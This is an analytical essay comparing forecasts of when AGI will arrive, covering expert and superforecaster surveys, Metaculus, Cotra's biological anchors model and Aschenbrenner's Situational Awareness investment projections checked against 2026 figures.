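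The October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers produced much earlier dates. It defined AGI loosely enough that 22.3% said it already exists. Playtech reports that another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so 66% expected AGI by about 2031 or thought it had arrived. In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of respondents must therefore belong to both groups, and they either expect the breakthrough within about five years or believe it has already happened.

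### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and tournament

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's panel, which answers monthly surveys. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The medians of 2050 and 2047 for AGI come from the April and May 2026 wave. In that wave, the experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, if it arrives this century. After accounting for the 20% chance that it does not, the overall chance of AGI by the end of the 2030s is roughly 20%.

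The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave 2042, eight years earlier than the institute's panel, for a target that is harder in most respects. It includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas the institute allows them to cost up to five times as much. The institute also requires most of its panel to agree that AGI exists, which could delay its date a little. The other differences in definition should have made the researchers' date later, so definitions don't explain the gap and the two groups of experts disagree.

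The experts also disagree so widely that their median forecast describes few of them. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%.

Some of the panel's answers are hard to reconcile with each other. In the 2026 wave, the median expert expected METR's measure of task length to grow by a factor of 2.3 in about eight months, to 3.4 hours in December. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the figure would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. Growing by a further factor of 2.4 over three years or more would mean slowing to less than a quarter of the pace forecast for 2026, almost as soon as that year ended. The experts may have expected a slowdown, but they are at least as likely to have answered each question separately. Superforecasters expected the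 figure to reach eight hours in 2028, which requires a much milder slowdown, and the public said 2037.

The Forecasting Research Institute also misreported one of its own results at first. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert said 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a very different claim. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

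Earlier dates from superforecasters come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for four months in 2022. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes how 169 forecasters worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among them, while Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute could not reward people in 2022 for being right about 2060, so for the distant questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

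Between 32 and 34 superforecasters estimated when "advanced AI" would arrive. Their median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The 23 or 24 experts who answered gave a median of 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. To count, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. 80,000 Hours treats this as Metaculus's definition of general AI, but Hadshar notes that it includes only some of Metaculus's conditions and is easier to meet.

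A stricter test was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while the experts put it at 3% and 45.5%.

The forecasts were still inconsistent after careful deliberation. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. About 26% of them thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

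During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' medians for advanced AI also fell by 38%. The AI specialists' spread grew by 35%, although there were only nine of them. Forecasters may agree more after discussion because the best argument persuaded them or because they deferred to each other.

### How the Metaculus dates moved

Metaculus gives more weight to users who have been right before, and its dates move far more than any survey's. The median forecast for weakly general AI began at 2055. It dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. In April 2022 it fell sharply again. Users attributed this drop to PaLM, a Google model that outperformed GPT-3 mainly because Google had trained it on more computing power. Alexander objects that PaLM only confirmed what most people already believed,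 and notes that the release of ChatGPT later that year hardly changed the date.

On 31 October 2022, when the XPT closed, the median forecast was 2028. In the second half of 2026 it was September 2027. The date has moved very little in four years, while the wait has shrunk from more than five years to about one. A good forecast should be this stable, and a stable date is also much easier to test than one that keeps moving later.

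Forecasts on the harder question, about general AI, have been less steady. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away, and by October 2022 it was 2040. By early 2025 it had fallen to about 2031. Over the following year the median moved back to 2033, and the date by which forecasters saw a 25% chance of general AI moved from 2027 to 2029. Later in 2026 the median moved earlier again, to November 2030.

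The date can reasonably move in both directions, because a forecaster who learns something discouraging should choose a later one. A date that only ever moved one way would be more suspicious, since users could have predicted the next revision and made it in advance. But a median that can move by more than two years within months is imprecise, so the difference between 2030 and 2033 is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

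### Overconfidence and bias in forecasts that can be scored

Forecasters are overconfident when their intervals are too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside them too often, on either side. They should keep the date and widen the interval. Forecasters are biased when outcomes fall mostly on one side of their forecasts, for instance because progress keeps arriving earlier than they predicted, and they should shift the date.

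The researchers surveyed in 2016 seemed to have neither fault. AI Impacts had asked them about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a history essay for school, and Alexander graded their answers in June 2023. By his count, they were too early on six and too late on six. Only one outcome fell outside their interval, because AI still could not beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds. They had predicted the history essay for 2023, the year he judged that AI managed it.

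Grading like this is subjective, and Alexander's own tables are inconsistent about two milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video. One table marks both as achieved by 2022, and another marks both as not achieved. If neither counts, the number of milestones that arrived earlier than the 2016 panel predicted falls from six to four, and the panel's forecasts look somewhat too optimistic.

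The 2022 researchers did worse on the same milestones. Alexander found that nine had happened earlier than they predicted and none later, and that eight had happened before the researchers gave them even a 10% chance of having happened. At least three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median prediction for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT achieved five more within three months of the survey's end. The researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years.

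By June 2023, nine milestones had arrived before the 2022 panel's median dates and none had arrived after them. But every median date was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late yet. A fairer comparison uses all 32 milestones. If the panel had been well calibrated, about three would have arrived before the date by which it gave them a 10% chance, but eight did. That still points to a bias towards dates that were too late, although one product was responsible for most of it. The panel also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order.

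Forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2016 researchers expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, by 2051, and in 2022 they expected this by 2027. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

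If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in 43 of the events they give a 2.3% chance will happen. A single such event therefore proves little, especially when the institute chose it because it was surprising. It still favours the specialists, who gave it an 8.6% chance, over the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, by nearly 4 to 1. According to 80,000 Hours, some of the superforecasters' predictions about the growth of training compute have also failed.

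The 2026 panel has so far erred in the same direction. METR's May result nearly reached the experts' year-end prediction, and the institute itself concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel has begun to raise its forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

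Metaculus users have a better record on AI, though it is weaker than their record on other subjects. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with those of a simple formula that predicts an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The advantage on AI was therefore about 70% of the overall one, although Alexander puts it at about half. The gap might exist only because Metaculus's AI questions are harder.

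Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, whose well-known 2020 model derives a date for AI from the cost of computing, registered forecasts for 2025. When she later scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence, they were too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her prediction.

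On revenue she made the opposite mistake. She predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning December's revenue times twelve, would reach $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion. She had started from a 2024 figure of $4.5 billion supplied by Sage, the group that ran the survey, and multiplied it by about 3.8. A friend who looked into it told her that the 2024 figure was really about $6.4 billion. The same multiplier would then have given about $24 billion:

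with Sage's baseline: 30.5 / 17 ≈ 1.8, an error of 0.25 OOM

with the higher baseline: 30.5 / 24 ≈ 1.3, an error of 0.10 OOM

A bad figure for the year that had just ended may therefore account for more than half of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Her judgement about growth was only slightly too cautious.

The direction of the errors depends on the forecaster and the subject. Since 2022, large groups of researchers and superforecasters have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. Cotra overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated revenue, and company heads have predicted dates that were too early. Overconfidence is a more general problem. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI, and their intervals were too narrow. Outcomes also fell below the lower limits that researchers gave in 2022 far too often.

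The panels' known errors are a good reason to widen any published range for AGI, but a weaker reason to move the dates earlier. The errors concern tests and single skills, and a system can win a mathematics medal long before it can do every desk job at a competitive price. Several of them also have the same cause, the sudden success of large language models, which won't surprise forecasters a second time.

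Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 are easier to judge because they come with ranges. Her median for the three companies' annualised revenue is $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. If she is too low by a factor of 1.8 again, the outcome will be about $197 billion, well inside the range. She also listed five tasks that AI will probably be able to do by then and five that it probably will not, and she expects to be right about four in each list. Getting all ten right would be a mild sign that she is underconfident.

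## The biological anchors model, which derives a date from the cost of computing

Cotra's 2020 model forecasts decades ahead, unlike her forecasts for 2025 and 2026, which cover about a year. She described the model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report of more than 200 pages, while working for Open Philanthropy.

TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra meant a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured a model that could do almost all the tasks of remote workers, which is close to AGI without the robotics.

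She first estimates how much computing, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. She then estimates when a company or government could afford that much, as algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

### How much computing a transformative model might need

Nobody has trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into making a brain. There is no single right way to count that computation, so she used six, which she called anchors.

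The lifetime anchor counts what one brain does while growing up. At about 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, that makes 10^24 FLOP. AI models already needed far more examples than a child does, so she multiplied this by about 1,000. The evolution anchor counts every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm:

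10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The three neural-network anchors start from the size of the brain instead. They assume a model that performs about 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The cost of training is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

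The number of data points rises with the number of parameters. Cotra calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for learning to master a new profession. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges: up to about 17 minutes, up to 12 days, and up to 32 years.

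As a rough check, the middle of the medium range is about nine hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds, and a reader of Cotra's report put its median data requirement at 22 trillion data points. Multiplying gives about 7 × 10^33 FLOP. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a median for this anchor about four times as high. That is a small difference on a scale that runs from 10^28 to 10^41.

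The last anchor, based on the human genome, assumes a model that needs as much computing to run as those in the neural-network anchors but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The medians below are from Epoch AI's summary, and the weights are from Cotra's report. The summary reverses two of her weights, giving 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
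|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% |

Some of the ranges behind these medians included amounts of computing that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra reasoned that if that were enough, somebody would have built a transformative model by then, or at least made a lot of money from a weaker one. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, roughly what it took to train the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of amounts from there up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

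The anchors' weights, added up starting from the one that requires the least computation, reach half their total in the medium-horizon range. The strangest anchors therefore affect the forecast date less than they seem to. According to Alexander, a model with only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same date.

### When somebody could afford it

Three trends bring the requirement within reach:

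- **Algorithms.** The computing needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- **Prices.** A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by a factor of about a million.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending on the largest run then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows by 3% a year.

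Cotra based the spending ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She put a 10% chance on transformative AI requiring more computing than any of the anchors, and assumed that in that case it would not arrive this century.

Together, these inputs gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the chance by late dates, because researchers would have had time to find other routes to it.

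### How spending growth moves the date

Suppose that a transformative model needs a million times more computing than anyone can afford today. That is a gap of six orders of magnitude, or about 20 doublings. If the requirement and the price each halve every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two, the gap closes in

20 / (1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) = 20 / 1.3 ≈ 15 years

Changing only the spending forecast gives very different dates:

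| Spending on the largest run | Doublings per year, all three trends | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does not grow | 0.8 | 25 |
| Doubles every two years | 1.3 | 15 |
| Doubles every year | 1.8 | 11 |

The last row assumes that someone will keep paying for larger training runs. Starting from $1 billion, the 15-year path ends with a training run of about $200 billion, and the 11-year path ends with one of about $2 trillion. The second exceeds Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP, which is $200 billion in an economy of $20 trillion, roughly the size of America's in 2020. Spending that doubles every year reaches that ceiling after eight years. From then on, the gap shrinks almost entirely through better algorithms and cheaper computing, and it closes less than a year sooner than on the slower path. An argument for an early date based on fast spending growth therefore also depends on how high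 spending can go.

The same calculation works with Cotra's own numbers. In 2025 the largest training run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Five years of better algorithms would have halved the medium-horizon requirement about twice, from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 8 × 10^33, which is just over seven orders of magnitude more than the largest run would use. At 1.3 doublings a year, that gap closes around 2044. The model's overall median is later because some of the other anchors require far more compute.

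The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered questions about several of the same inputs, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's. They expected the most expensive training run to cost about $35 million in 2024, and their later figures imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years. Replacing her forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms with theirs moves the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090. Their forecast of slow growth in spending accounts for more of that shift than any other input. Their spending forecast for 2024 was too low, since GPT-4 had probably already cost more than $35 million in 2022.

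### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She also raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. These were her personal estimates, not results from a new run of the model. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) explains the change.

Her main reason was that she now thought a model could be transformative if it automated most AI research and engineering, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. She had previously assumed that the model itself must automate science in general. The change also made short training horizons more plausible, because such a model might not have to learn new skills quickly, which she had expected to require long horizons.

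She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. A tenfold difference is a little over three doublings, which at 1.3 doublings a year brings the date forward by only about two and a half years, a quarter of her revision.

The third change was that Cotra, who had extended each trend separately, now thought spending and research should respond to progress. If AI products make money, companies will put more into chips and research, so algorithms and hardware will improve faster than the old trends suggest. A spending forecast would then affect the date in two ways, through the size of the largest training run and through the research it pays for.

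In the revision, Cotra also guessed that there was about a 15% chance that somebody would train transformative AI for less than $10 billion.

### Whether the anchors bear on the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the report's best-known critic, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expected AI earlier than Cotra did. He thinks the computation done by a brain, or by worms over a billion years of evolution, is almost no guide to how much a machine will need, because the requirement depends on the method. He expected the decisive methods to be ones not yet invented. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and a trend in the efficiency of existing machines would not have captured that change.

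He also pointed to the record of such estimates. In Alexander's 2022 paraphrase of the dispute, reproduced in *Bio Anchors*, he predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. Cotra's side answered that her method would also have pointed to around 2050 if somebody had used it in earlier years. If so, the method doesn't keep AGI a fixed number of years away, though its date could still be wrong.

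Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He still defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky) as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. Training one enormous model is a crude way to build AI, he argued, and if it would work by 2050, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky's unknown inventions are therefore a reason to expect AI sooner rather than to ignore the calculation.

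This is a good defence of the report's claim that AI could well arrive this century, a claim that many people in 2020 would have found surprising. It's a weaker defence of 2050 as a best guess, because an upper limit of 2050 is equally consistent with AI arriving in 2027. Cotra treated the result as more than a limit, since she wrote in 2022 that the model's 2020 probabilities had been roughly her own.

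In 2022, researchers at DeepMind exposed a more specific weakness when they found that developers could get better models for the same money by training smaller ones on more data. Cotra's model fixes the size of the network at roughly the brain's, so using more data for each parameter raises the computing requirement and pushes the forecast date back. Readers of her update objected that a cheaper way to train good models can't make transformative AI more expensive, because developers could still use the old way. The objection is right if the goal is a certain level of ability. The later date follows only if the network has to be the size of a brain, which Yudkowsky disputes.

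Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model from 2023, keeps Cotra's trends but estimates the computing requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default settings gave a median of 2036. It also reports that when other forecasters' inputs were used, the growth of spending again made the biggest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress, so the date still depends on a forecast of investment.

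### Which inputs proved wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared researcher Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Alexander applied the results to Cotra's original model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Both versions were close on the growth of spending and the fall in computing prices. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, far below Epoch AI's figure of about 200%.

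Effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Faster progress in algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra's settings for later years multiply to only about 2.5, so the expected 3.6 must come from Davidson's version or from the fast growth that Cotra assumed before 2025.

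Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because she thought researchers could improve a narrow, well-defined benchmark faster than a transformative system. The adjustment went the wrong way, but it explains only about 30% of her error, since a halving every 16 months is a gain of 68% a year, still far below 200%. Alexander blames the choice of task, because by then researchers had found most of the easy savings in image recognition but had much more left to gain at the frontier.

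Alexander credits Cotra with predicting the boom in data centres, but her model's input was the cost of a single training run. Companies also use data centres to serve customers and run experiments, so spending on them is an imperfect test of her forecast. Her growth rate could be right even if her estimate of $1 billion for a training run in 2025 was too high. By 2022 she was already a little less confident that a run would cost that much by 2025.

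Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but this doesn't show that algorithmic progress was Cotra's only serious mistake. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander, argues that her big mistake was her estimate of how much computing AGI needs. One critic kept all of Cotra's trends, replaced only that estimate with one he considered reasonable, and also got a median of about 2030. Since both corrections lead to about the same date, the date can't show which one is right. Researchers can measure algorithmic progress now, but they won't know how much computing AGI needs until somebody builds it.

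Alexander tries to test the anchors with METR's measurements of task length. He rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI. But he confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long the tasks that a finished model can complete would take people, while Cotra's horizon concerns how much experience each training example needs. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do work that takes hours, which suggests that long tasks may not need equally long training examples and, if anything, favours the anchors that require less compute.

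Alexander also treats Cotra's 2050 as a failed forecast, because most people in the discussion he follows now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He is judging it against other forecasts, since 2050 is still 24 years away. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still gave 2050, though on a different definition. One of the model's inputs has proved wrong, however, and correcting it moves the model's date earlier, provided that algorithms keep improving at the recent rate.

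A wider range would have protected Cotra from much of this. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for using single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. In the example with a gap of six orders of magnitude, raising algorithmic progress from 32% to 200% a year cuts the wait from 15 years to 8 with the same spending forecast.

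## The Situational Awareness forecast of AGI by 2027 and a trillion-dollar cluster

Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year between 2020 and 2025, much faster than Cotra's model assumed. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024, bases its forecast on almost exactly that rate. It predicts AGI by 2027 and gives investment figures for every second year up to 2030. The dates for several of those figures have now passed, but the date for AGI has not.

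OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. So he stood to gain if investors believed him, but his figures are specific enough to check.

### Counting orders of magnitude up to 2027

The argument in Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* starts from two of OpenAI's language models. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOM between them. If it grows by about as much again by the end of 2027, he expects another jump of the same size, which would probably take AI past people with PhDs. He extends three trends:

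- Training compute for the leading models had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year, roughly a factor of three, mainly because companies spent more on it.
- Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by about another 0.5 OOM a year. The best data came from image recognition, and Epoch AI had estimated a similar rate for language models.
- Developers had made models more usable by training them to follow instructions, letting them reason step by step and giving them tools. Aschenbrenner calls this "unhobbling". He gives it no yearly rate but thinks it matters about as much as either of the other trends.

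Compute and algorithms together add one order of magnitude a year, or four in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess is about five, with a range of three to six. To reach five by the end of 2027, either algorithms have to improve faster than their trend or someone has to train a model on a cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he calls only plausible. Counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, also gives about five, but over more than five years.

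He expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like a remote colleague. In 2024 a model could use a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning well, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. In an experiment with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOM more compute during play had replaced 1 OOM of training compute. He guessed from this that letting a model think 10,000 times longer might improve it as much as 1,000 times more training. Developers have since made progress in this direction. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to raise one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without repeating the far larger earlier training on text.

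Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He also expects it to automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely, which is a broader claim. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and elsewhere writes that "we are on course" for it, but he gives no probability. If 2027 ends without AGI, "we are on course" will have been wrong, though "strikingly plausible" could still have been reasonable.

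The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest step in the argument. Nobody has a scale on which the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student equals the gap between a high-school student and a researcher. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph about the American Civil War but could barely count to five, so it didn't resemble a child of any age. Aschenbrenner admits that such comparisons are flawed, yet his 2027 forecast depends on this one. Counting OOMs shows how much effective compute developers will have, but predicting what their models will be able to do requires other evidence.

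Aschenbrenner also worried that developers would run out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the internet holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Repeating the same text helps very little after about 16 passes. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", but guessed that developers would overcome the shortage with text written by models and practice on problems.

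### How he derived the investment figures

Section IIIa of *Situational Awareness*, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", forecasts the largest training cluster and total annual AI investment worldwide. Aschenbrenner measures the cluster's computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that leading developers were buying in 2024.

| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
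|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The first row comes from outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older chip with a third to a half of the H100's performance. At $1 per chip per hour, two to three years of use costs between $440 million and $660 million. Aschenbrenner gets the same result by pricing 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each and assuming that chips make up half the cost of a cluster:

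10,000 × $25,000 × 2 = $500 million

People often put the cost of GPT-4 at $100 million, which is roughly the price of renting the chips for three months. Aschenbrenner objects that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for only three months, and that developers also need the cluster for experiments and failed runs.

From there, compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year. Power grows just as fast, because he assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout. Cost grows more slowly, because a dollar buys more computing each year. At 2022 prices, the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner writes that a 35% yearly improvement in computing per dollar would bring this down to $1 trillion, but over eight years it brings it down further:

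$5 trillion / 1.35^8 ≈ $450 billion

The trillion-dollar figure doesn't follow from the rate of improvement Aschenbrenner gives. A rate of 22% a year would give $1 trillion. His total may still be reasonable, because he warns that all these numbers are rough and expects the need for new power plants to push costs up.

His forecast of total investment also includes the chips that run AI products for customers. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

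| Year | World AI investment | AI's power use, as a share of US electricity production | AI chips, as a share of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 100% | 400% |

Situational Awareness based its estimate of total AI investment in 2024 on Nvidia's data-centre sales, which it forecast would reach about $100 billion a year. It then allowed for other chip makers and for buildings, cooling and power, which make up close to half of a data centre's cost, and arrived at $100 billion to $200 billion. It projected that the total would roughly double every year after 2024. The total would grow more slowly than the largest cluster because a few developers would take a growing share of all chips.

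The 2030 total is hard to defend with his own precedents. To show that $1 trillion a year was possible by 2027, he cites British railway investment in the 1840s, which over ten years totaled about 40% of the country's annual GDP. The same share of US GDP today would be about $11 trillion. His 2030 figure is nearly three-quarters of that in a single year, although it covers the whole world.

Aschenbrenner thinks it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turns out harder than he expects. His table implies a $100 billion cluster in about 2027, so the AGI date could be right even if nobody builds the trillion-dollar one.

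### The forecasts for 2026 against the outcome

| Forecast for 2026 | Predicted | Latest figure | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment | $500 billion | $600–700 billion, all capital spending by four companies | 1.2–1.4 if it all counts as AI |
| Computing power of the largest cluster | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.11 million at the largest site | 1.1 |
| Power of the largest cluster | 1 GW | 1.04 GW at the largest site, without cooling | 1.0 |
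| Cost of the largest cluster | Tens of billions of dollars | $35.8 billion | Within the range |
| One large company's AI revenue run rate, by the middle of the year | $100 billion | About $65 billion | 0.65 |

The first row uses total capital spending as a proxy for AI investment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, based on the companies' guidance. These totals include spending on warehouses and ordinary data centres but exclude spending by all other investors. If the four companies spend $650 billion in 2026, the midpoint of the projection, and three-quarters of it goes to AI, they will invest nearly $490 billion in AI.

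National accounts provide a second check on Aschenbrenner's $500 billion forecast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, American investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Aschenbrenner equates $1 trillion with about 3% of American GDP, so 1.4% is about $470 billion a year. That includes some spending unrelated to AI but excludes spending outside the United States. His forecast looks about right, or slightly low. He also thought the annual total could pass $1 trillion in 2027.

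Using the four companies' total spending as a stand-in for AI investment makes it harder to judge the growth rate he forecast. Their spending grew by a factor of 2.9 from 2024 to 2026, while he expected AI investment to grow by a factor of 3.3. But if $100 billion of their spending each year had nothing to do with AI, their AI spending would have grown from $124 billion to $550 billion, a factor of 4.4. The totals don't separate AI spending from other spending, so we can't tell from them whether his forecast was a little too high or clearly too low.

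An audit from June 2025, a year after the essays, also found that total investment was in line with Aschenbrenner's forecast. The four companies planned to spend about $320 billion that year, compared with the roughly $300 billion he had projected, and they spent nearly 30% more than planned.

The audit found that the largest cluster was behind schedule. The trend in Situational Awareness implied about 300,000 H100-equivalents by then, but the largest verifiable training jobs used 100,000 to 150,000. According to later data from Epoch AI, one site, which Amazon built at New Carlisle for Anthropic, had 300,000 in the same month. The results differ because the audit counted only chips working together on one training run, whereas Epoch AI counts all the chips at a site.

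The same problem affects the 2026 figures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that this data centre in Memphis, whose chips belong to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August and could supply them with 946 MW. By November New Carlisle had more power, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Both figures exceed the average power use of the city of San Diego, which is about 800 MW. Aschenbrenner's estimate included cooling, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

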